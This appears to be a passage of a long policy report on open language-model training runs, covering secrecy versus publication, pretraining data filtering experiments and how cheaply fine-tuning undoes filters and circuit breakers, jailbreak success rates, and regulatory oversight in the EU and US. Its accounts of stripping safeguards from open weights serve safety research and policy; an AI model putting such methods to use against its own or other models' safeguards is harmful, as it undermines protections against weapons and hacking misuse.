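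Arcee's choice of Muon shows the reasoning behind that rule, although the rule sounds excessive. News of Moonshot's success with Muon was enough to persuade the company to use it.

The policy also explains why secrecy is hard to maintain. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks it is *p*^*n*. With 30 people who are each 95% reliable, the chance is 21%. Conjecture therefore limited who knew what, even among its staff, and accepted that this would make collaboration harder.

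Leahy has said that this was less of a reversal than it looked, because EleutherAI had already withheld some discoveries. But the default did change. People at EleutherAI discussed their work in public unless there was a reason not to, while Conjecture's policy made any project that might plausibly advance capabilities secret from the start. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

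EleutherAI still releases corpora, training code and checkpoints. It describes AI technologies as both promising and potentially dangerous, and argues that independent researchers must be able to study them. It now also develops safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, and runs a programme on pretraining safety with the research organisation FAR.AI.

### Policies between openness and secrecy

The argument that stronger weights are already available would fail for a group whose next model would be the strongest anyone could download. Suppose a research collective is in that position, its model will still be weaker than the best closed ones, and it normally publishes its logs as it works.

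One option is a staged release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then one with 355 million, and finished that November with the version with 1.5 billion (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a test case. The collective could publish its smaller models first and give selected testers access to the large one. This would give it time to find and fix problems before the full release, although small models may not show what the large one can do.

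Publishing the recipe during the run would not make this pointless. Anyone copying the model would still need a cluster and, at Marin's pace, nearly three months of pretraining. A company with an idle cluster might catch up sooner, but it is unlikely to be the misuser the collective is worried about.

The collective could instead withhold selected details. Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 suggests that missing details can greatly weaken an outsider's copy, though some of the faults were his own mistakes and he thought he could easily fix the rest. Withholding details also stops honest researchers from repeating the run. It makes the most sense for a new method that greatly reduces the compute needed, and the least for a list of data sources, which auditors need. If the concern is a set of papers on dangerous pathogens, the better solution is to remove them from the training data.

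A third policy is to delay publication. If the collective published its logs a year after the run, leading companies would probably learn little from them, while researchers could still study the model's history. But outsiders could no longer warn the team about a mistake in time to fix it, and such warnings are a main reason to develop openly. The delay would reduce misuse only if somebody used the time to prepare.

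Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models' lead over open ones at about six months. It suggests that if the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, they might use that time to warn people of a danger from open models and prepare for it. A rule of releasing only behind the frontier would make that lead deliberate. The collective could publish at once if the frontier means the best closed model, but not if it means the best model available for download. If everyone followed the second version, open models would stop improving, because nobody could release a model stronger than the best one already available.

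Even the looser rule has critics. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism", with users unable to inspect or control services they depend on. Models behind the frontier can also be unsafe. If the best closed model could help someone make a weapon and its developer prevented this by monitoring users, a slightly less capable open model could still be dangerous because nobody would be monitoring it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open weights to set lower warning thresholds than closed developers do. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, goes further and would allow release only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks.

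The collective in the example would probably do best to keep publishing ordinary logs and failures but hold the final weights until testers have tried to misuse them, including by fine-tuning. It could also delay publishing any unusually large gain in efficiency. Checkpoints would need the same treatment as the final weights, since a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model.

These decisions are hard to make during a public discussion. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that EleutherAI could review its major releases but could not review every conversation on an open server in the same way, and had to rely on the community's norms. The team behind a project like Marin would therefore need to agree before a run on what to hold back and which test results would lead them to stop publishing. Marin's preregistered forecasts could give some warning of how capable the model will be. But they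 are forecasts of loss, and two models with the same loss can differ in how well they answer questions about pathogens, so the team would also have to test checkpoints for dangerous abilities during the run.

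## What open runs let safety researchers test

Developers test checkpoints during a training run to catch dangerous abilities before release. If the checkpoints are published, outside researchers can later use them to find out how those abilities arose. Many safety questions depend on what data a model was trained on and when, which researchers could only guess from the finished weights alone.

### What weights leave out

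Open training runs help researchers check how often a model saw a passage it can recite, and whether it worked out the answer to a hard exam question or read it in training. With the corpus, they can search for the passage and count the copies. If they also have the data order and checkpoints, they can find the step at which the model first trained on the passage and compare its loss on the passage just before and after. If that loss drops sharply while the loss on similar, unseen passages hardly moves, the model has probably memorised the text.

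Checkpoints also show when a behaviour appeared. If a model flatters its users after post-training but the base model did not, researchers can look for the cause in post-training. Comparisons within pretraining are harder to interpret because the learning rate usually changes as the model trains on new text, and either could explain a change in behaviour. Oba and colleagues avoided this by holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. They released 386 checkpoints, and in the main runs, any two from the same run differ only in how much text the model has been trained on.

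It is harder to show which documents produced a behaviour, because even if a search turns up thousands of suspicious pages, the model might have behaved the same way without them. To find out, researchers have to train two models on data that differs only in those pages, starting both from a shared checkpoint if the pages come late enough in the run.

Differences between two models can be due to chance. PolyPythias repeats the training of the smaller Pythia models with different random starting points, so researchers can see how much results vary by chance. Few groups can afford such repeats for larger models.

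### Keeping a subject out of the corpus

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, but a model never trained on text about bioweapons should be harder to misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without the relevant biology in the training data. EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, collaborated on the project.

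The team used WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons research, such as virology. The team built its filter using the 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects that are supplied with the benchmark.

The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a small classifier. A language model extracted technical terms from many of the papers, and 6,178 of these terms went into the blocklist. Any document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The classifier then determines which of the other documents to drop. Because the blocklist is only a word search, the whole process added less than 1% to the training compute. On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

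O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia architecture. The last 50 billion tokens were a midtraining mix similar to the one Ai2 used for OLMo 2. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong" filter, the team skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8% to 9% of documents. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it dropped 5% of documents.

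Scores on the original benchmark would have been misleading. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right from the answer choices alone. The team removed those 405 questions and also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
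|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on either biology test, so the filtered models were at about chance when they rated answers separately. On multiple choice, however, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at spotting likely answers rather than knowledge of biology.

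The filters did little or no harm to general ability. It is safer to conclude that the weak filter did no measurable harm than that it helped, because nearly all of the apparent gain comes from LAMBADA, the last-word test. The LAMBADA score rose by 7 points in one evaluation but by only about 2 in another from the same paper.

### Teaching the subject back

The team then simulated an attacker who had the weights and relevant text by training the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse on the benchmark than the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the work.

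The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It initially worked about as well as filtering, but a little further training on the biology papers brought the knowledge back, and so did training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on Wikipedia had no such effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

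Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts this way, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination resisted an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the abstract.

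This is a serious weakness for models that can search the web. It matters less when the attacker could easily find and read the information without a model, and more when the model can combine or apply what it finds better than the attacker can.

The team also reported that training on deliberately false biology, which it had hoped would protect a model better than filtering alone, often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well. Without this report, another group might have spent a large training budget on the same idea.

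A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs. EleutherAI argues that nobody had studied the question properly before because academics could rarely afford pretraining and companies had commercial and legal reasons to keep their data private.

### Later tests of how long filtering lasts

Three studies from 2026 examine how durable filtering is, and they are less encouraging:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual medical tokens.
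- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training of models that read protein sequences instead of text. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, then added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, changing the parameters to make the model worse at predicting them.

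For each filter, the table shows the amount of later training on the removed subject. The protein model's token count is an estimate from its reported compute.

| Study | Largest model | Later training | Share of pretraining tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Still behind the unfiltered model on biology questions |
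| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25% to 0.4% | Caught up at predicting viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Caught up at predicting medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, both defences | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | Caught up at predicting medical text |

The second defence made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, but undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens of training. For a model of that size, this requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one of Marin's GPUs could do in half a minute.

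The results differ so much partly because the studies used different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it knows enough medicine to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi also trained their models on only about 20 tokens per parameter, so the unfiltered model had learned little medicine and was easy to match. Their figures do not show that someone could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter in seconds.

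The filter would still be cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks costs about $50, and that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. For their own largest model, recovery cost $47 to $79. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance. The filtered models were still behind at that point, but even ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

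O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They think finding the right text may be harder. The WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and papers on real weapons would be harder to collect than papers on a harmless stand-in. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who have the weights but neither the text nor the expertise to gather it.

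Data filtering also has less of an advantage over other safeguards than it first appeared to. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model with whole documents removed took only 1.5 times as many tokens to retrain as one treated with a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Hiding individual tokens instead raised this to 13 times. They also found that token filtering made their largest model as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. That figure measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and undoing the filter takes far less than 7,000 times the effort.

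### Why Kimi's hacking score fell so little

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The 9.5-point drop is about as large as the 9-point drop that the weak filter caused in the biology multiple-choice score. But the biology filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, whereas Moonshot's new model lost only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 and is still far better at hacking than the old one.

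Moonshot may have removed the material too late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered it from the first training step. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' sizes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the model had already been trained on whatever was in K3's pretraining corpus, and Moonshot could only avoid strengthening any related skills it had learned.

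Hacking skills are also harder to separate from useful skills than facts about viruses are. Finding and fixing a fault in a program takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists attack and defence in computer security as a case where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

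The tests also differ. WMDP-Bio mostly tests whether a model has learned certain facts, whereas Moonshot's concern, according to Maier, was the ability to write working exploits. A model writing an exploit can usually read the program it is attacking, which gives it much of the information it needs, as in the experiment with abstracts. K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task, and general problem-solving skill could make up for missing examples.

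Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these explanations contributes. They can test the finished model, but Moonshot does not appear to have released the training data or the version that scored 90.5%. With both, researchers could check what Moonshot removed and measure how quickly the skill returns.

### Facts, tendencies and later safety training

O'Brien and colleagues also examined why filtering protects better against dangerous knowledge than against bad behaviour. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to give harmful answers, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour.

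O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a few documents to explain a laboratory method, but can produce abuse without being trained on any particular document. It may even need some examples of abuse to recognise and avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but two small models are not much evidence for it.

A filter can also affect how well later safety training works. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

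Their explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering questions about neurology. This suggests that developers who filter out whole documents should check afterwards that refusals still work properly. Nobody could have found this by studying a single finished model, because the comparison needs models that differ only in their training data.

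All these experiments on language models used public corpora. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Hugging Face's FineWeb, and tested durability with medical papers from the Common Pile, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Open data is useful even to researchers at companies with large private corpora, such as Rathi at Anthropic, because it lets them publish results that others can repeat.

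### What a published filter gives away

The same openness can undermine the safeguard. Anyone can train on the unfiltered version of a public corpus, so a filter protects only the models of developers who choose to use it. A published filter can also help someone who wants to train an existing model on the missing text. It shows what its makers judged dangerous, and anyone can run it on the public corpus and keep the documents it rejects. If suitable text is what most attackers lack, publishing both the corpus and the filter weakens the main defence.

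This problem is most acute when researchers want a clean comparison. Ideally, they would have two corpora that differ only in the filter, but anyone could then subtract one from the other to get exactly the documents that the filter removed. Ai2 released both the pool and the final mix for Olmo 3, but comparing them reveals less, because Ai2 excluded most of the missing documents for reasons unrelated to danger.

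O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the removed documents, and they redacted the descriptions of threats in their prompts. They could publish this much because they studied a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A team filtering out real weapons knowledge should probably also withhold its list of terms and its trained classifier.

Complete secrecy would also be a mistake, because outsiders could not check the filter for faults. A filter that removes too much could leave a model ignorant of ordinary medicine, and one that works only in English could miss the same information in other languages. EleutherAI points out that some companies say they filter for safety, but none explains how they do it, how much text they remove or what difference it makes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the filtering method, the share of text removed from each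 source, the test results, and models trained with and without the filter. Vetted researchers could have access to the rest. WMDP already has a similar arrangement for its papers, which people must apply for.

### From small models to frontier models

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. It scored 53% on the full benchmark, compared with 67% for OLMo 2 7B and 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which are about the same size but were trained on far more text. None of the team's models had gone through post-training or could use tools, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about a frontier model that can reason for hours and search the web.

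Some evidence suggests that filtering training data removes more capability as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this across the range of sizes they tested, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

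The evidence on durability is mixed. As models grew, the share of pretraining tokens needed to undo the filter rose in the protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Frontier developers also train larger models on more text, so Rathi and Radford's result may be the better guide. Even with Glarou and Jaggi's extra defence, the share fell from about 0.017% to 0.010% as the models grew from 113 million to 1 billion parameters, although the number of tokens needed rose fivefold.

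A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents will let through thirty times as many in a corpus thirty times larger, and a larger model may also learn more from each one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether larger models need stricter filters, and cites a test by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The details of filtering could matter a great deal, but developers often don't report how much text they removed.

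The general findings are therefore more likely to carry over than the numbers. A frontier model trained without a set of obscure facts will probably be poor at recalling them but able to use them if someone puts them in the prompt. There is no good reason to expect the filter's effect to last 10,000 steps, or any other particular number.

A matched pair of much larger models would be a better test. Another group could repeat the training run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with one subject removed from the data, and use the existing model as the control. At Ai2's estimate of $2.75 million for hardware, that run would cost almost six times as much as the whole computing contract for Deep Ignorance.

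## Public oversight of open training runs

Safety researchers can wait months for an experiment to finish, but a regulator may have to act sooner if it wants to stop a training run or test a model before the public can download it. Open publication makes some of a regulator's tasks easier and at least one nearly impossible.

### What an overseer may want to do

A regulator, a court or a government test centre such as the UK AI Security Institute could oversee an open training run. How openness affects the overseer's work depends on what the developer publishes and when.

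| Task | Publishing the weights | Publishing the data and recipe | Working in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that a run is happening | No difference, since the release comes later | No difference, for the same reason | Helps |
| Inspect the training data | Helps little | Helps a great deal | Helps if the data is public from the start |
| Test before release | No difference, though it helps outsiders test afterwards | Helps testers decide what to look for | Helps with timing, but hinders if checkpoints go out untested |
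| Monitor use | Hinders | No difference | No difference |
| Order a halt | No difference | Hinders, since others can repeat the run | Helps the overseer check that the run has stopped |
| Recall a model | Hinders | Hinders, since others can rebuild it | No difference |

Open publication helps public oversight most with training data. Anyone can search Olmo 3's corpus for private information without asking Ai2. An overseer who wants to inspect a closed company's data needs either the legal power to demand it or the company's cooperation.

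Open models are harder to monitor because nobody can watch a copy on a private machine. But many people use these models through hosting companies, which can log requests and cut off abusers. Xu and colleagues measured the speed of the larger Apertus 1.5 model at five such companies.

An order to halt a run would work about equally well on open and closed developers, because both need a large cluster. US law gives the government no general power to issue such an order. A July 2026 House bill would let it shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Even with that power, the government could not stop someone abroad from continuing the run from a published checkpoint.

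Oversight of open and closed models differs most when a government wants to recall one. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a single export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. No order could have removed an open-weights model from the machines of everyone who had downloaded it. James Landay told Stanford HAI that the episode shows how people who rely on closed models can lose them in a trade dispute. That warning is fair, but any effective government power to recall models carries this risk.

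### Marin and the compute thresholds

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because developers can estimate it before a run starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set 10²³ FLOP as the approximate threshold above which a model that generates text counts as general-purpose.

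California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no exemption for open models.

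Marin's 535-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain.

| Rule | Threshold | Position of Marin's model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 25 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | A quarter of it |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | One fortieth of it |
| US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | 10²⁶ FLOP | One fortieth of it |
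| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Unknown |

At its planned pace, the run passed the first threshold on its fourth day. The same cluster would have needed 320 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and almost nine years to reach California's. Post-training will add to Marin's total compute, but it would have to use three times as much as pretraining for the model to be presumed a systemic risk.

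Apertus is closer to the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens for its first release and about 2.2 trillion more for version 1.5, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training on another 6.6 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. Marin's model has more than seven times as many parameters but used about a third of the compute, because only 23 billion of them are active for each token.

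Better training recipes make any fixed compute threshold less effective. Marin's switch to a mixture of experts in theory cut the operations needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 6.7. If that gain held at this size, the older recipe would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold, to match the new model. A group that publishes an efficient recipe therefore helps other developers build stronger models without crossing a threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold as recipes improve, but it would then also cover older and weaker models.

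### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act exempts the developer of a free and open-source general-purpose model from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and an information pack for companies that build on the model, provided the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, in which case the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

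A developer can qualify without publishing its training data or code, so a company that releases only weights can get the same relief as Ai2. The summary is meant to fill part of that gap. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. For a model like Qwen, this may be the only public account of its training data. The summary adds little to what Apertus already publishes, though a newspaper publisher will find a list of domains easier to use than trillions of tokens.

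Xu and colleagues published a summary using this template and voluntarily wrote a second document for the EU's Code of Practice. They do not claim that either one satisfies a legal obligation. That caution is sensible because it isn't always clear when the Act applies to research groups. The Act covers models supplied on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and excludes models developed solely for research. A nonprofit that releases a model publicly on Hugging Face could plausibly argue that it falls outside the Act, but relying on that argument would be risky.

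The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission may learn of a run before training ends. Developers don't have to announce runs below the threshold.

### Advance notice in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government before very large training runs and to share their safety tests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. President Trump rescinded the order.

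The White House's current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), covers model releases rather than training runs. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also states that nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing of model development or publication.

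Companies may find "voluntary" oversight hard to refuse in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that OpenAI limited the June launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and that officials had to approve each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model.

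Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weights models made by US companies are exempt from the review. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), from China's state news agency, adds that the US government might review such models later if their abilities jumped. Marin's model would therefore probably be exempt, whatever its hacking ability.

Early testing matters most for open models because nobody can withdraw their weights after release, and a review after a jump in ability could come too late. The exemption makes some sense, since open models usually trail closed ones that the government has already tested. But it would be safer to exempt only open models that score well below models already available, and to test the rest before release.

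Open developers can hardly plan for the White House's review framework because it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent when officials previewed it in August. The order does let developers, including open projects like Marin, ask the government whether a model in training qualifies.

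Congress may replace this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

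### Export rules and published material

US export rules generally do not apply to technology or software that anyone can already obtain and pass on. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not published weights. The Commerce Department dropped it that May.

Export rules stop covering a training recipe once it is published, but they may still cover the same recipe if it is shared privately. Sharing unpublished technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same room. A collective that withholds its weights for safety testing should consider this when choosing testers abroad, although few models currently face specific controls. The government's order to Anthropic worked because the company still controlled its models. A similar order to an open developer would have to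 arrive before release.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 also exempt technology that is already public, so Marin could keep using the methods that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published.

The exemption may not help a Chinese lab that wants to publish a new method covered by the rules. Needing permission first would fit badly with live development, where a team may post new results every day. If Chinese companies published less as a result, the collectives would lose one of their main sources of ideas.

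### Who is responsible for the model

The EU Act places its main duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For Marin, the provider is most likely Open Athena, which employs the full-time engineers and announced the run. The outside researchers who helped with Snowball would not become providers by contributing code or experiments, since they did not decide what to release.

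Responsibility is harder to assign when a consortium develops the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the consortium or its coordinator. The coordinator of Soofi S is the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies. Droste and colleagues list only one person from the association, an adviser, while research institutes and companies did the technical work. Germany's economics ministry paid for the project, and Deutsche Telekom ran the computers. An overseer with an urgent question about the model would need to reach the engineers, so a consortium should name a responsible organisation that employs some of them.

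Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 makes a company or foundation responsible for a model merely because it donated the chips. That seems right for a donor with no say over the training. But whoever operates the machines has more practical power over a run than most regulators do. While the Apertus team was preparing version 1.5, its software downloaded images from so many websites that it set off the computing centre's security monitoring, and internet providers blocked a shared address. The team paused the downloads until it had built a better filter with the centre's staff. Later, another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, and Apertus could train only at night and on weekends.

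A government could ask operators that rent out or donate computing power to report very large training runs. This would cover closed developers that rent their chips as well as open projects, but not companies with their own data centres.

Responsibility is weakest when somebody retrains a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Marin's model, a third is about 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 trillion tokens. The simulated attackers in the Deep Ignorance experiments trained their models on 305 million tokens, about 1/20,000 of that.

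The limit spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large ones, but it has little connection with danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. Criminal law still applies to someone who uses the modified model for an attack, and a company that builds a product on it may have other duties under the AI Act. The rule works better when the original developer publishes its token and parameter counts, because anyone who continues the training can work out the total compute.

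### What Apertus can ask of deployers

A developer can't control later copies of its model, so it may try to stay in touch with the people who run them. Anyone who wants to download Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face must accept the acceptable-use policy, and the team can then send them updates.

An update channel is useful for reporting honest mistakes. A month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the two models. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model invent the result of a tool it had called, such as a search. The team corrected the setting before release. If somebody had found the fault after release, the team could have told everyone on its update list.

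The gate could not have made users install the correction. An attacker can click "accept" like anyone else, and somebody who gets a copy from another user, which the Apache licence allows, never accepts the policy or receives notices. The team also cannot use the gate to see what people do with the model or to switch off a copy if someone breaks the rules.

Tracing a copy back to its developer can be difficult too. Xu and colleagues report that the Apertus 1.5 models sometimes misidentify their provider, especially in less common languages, so a person harmed by a chatbot might complain to the wrong company.

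The team does not rely on the gate for safety. It accepts that further training can remove refusals, so it tests versions with the refusals removed and gives outside evaluators access to them. A single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release. Results on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, show why these precautions are necessary. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests, but with 31.5% when people had written prompts to get round its safeguards. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability, but that defence will weaken as Apertus improves.

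### Could live logs serve as an early warning?

An overseer who followed Marin's public record would have known about the 535-billion-parameter run from August 2026, at least three months before any release of the weights. The US framework gives the government at most a month's notice. The overseer would also have known the planned size, the data sources and the forecast loss, and could have calculated when the run would cross each threshold. Droste and colleagues also published their training dashboard, but only with the finished model, so it is useful for an audit but gives no advance warning.

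Marin's logs don't include regular tests for dangerous abilities, and the loss cannot replace such tests. Pretraining logs also don't cover changes made after pretraining. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, became far better at hacking than its predecessor, apparently without new pretraining. Testers would need to give checkpoints brief post-training before testing them, then repeat the tests after the actual post-training.

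A warning is also of little use unless somebody has agreed to act on it. Before the run, the team would have to choose the tests, set the score that triggers a pause and name the people who can order one. It would also need a way to deal with false alarms. If a test wrongly raises the alarm 5% of the time and the team tests ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

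Assuming the tests' errors are independent, a sensible rule would be to pause the release of new checkpoints after one bad result, and to stop the training only if a second, independent test confirmed it.

The team should not publish everything about these tests. Xu and colleagues keep the criteria for their manual safety review private because the criteria could help an attacker, but they share the review itself on request. Marin could do the same, while publicly announcing that a test had taken place and whether the run would continue.

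Even with good tests, the system would cover only developers who choose to work in the open. Their models are currently weaker than many others, and the strongest models come from companies that publish no logs. An overseer can still use Marin's record to estimate what a secret run of a given size might achieve, though a company with a better training recipe would exceed the estimate.

### Regulating each component separately

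Most of these rules treat openness as a single property. The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on the weights, and as far as outsiders can tell, the American one does too. In *Untangling AI Openness*, the published version of their law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers should consider each part of an AI system separately. They divide it into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people involved. Opening one component may improve safety while opening another harms it.

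They mainly argue that an all-or-nothing view makes a ban look like the only alternative to doing nothing. They cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They say it would have imposed continuing safety duties that no open-weights developer could meet, because nobody can update or restrain copies already in circulation. Separate rules for each component could be less drastic. For Marin, such rules might require dangerous-capability tests before the weights are released, encourage publication of the data sources and leave the failure reports unregulated.

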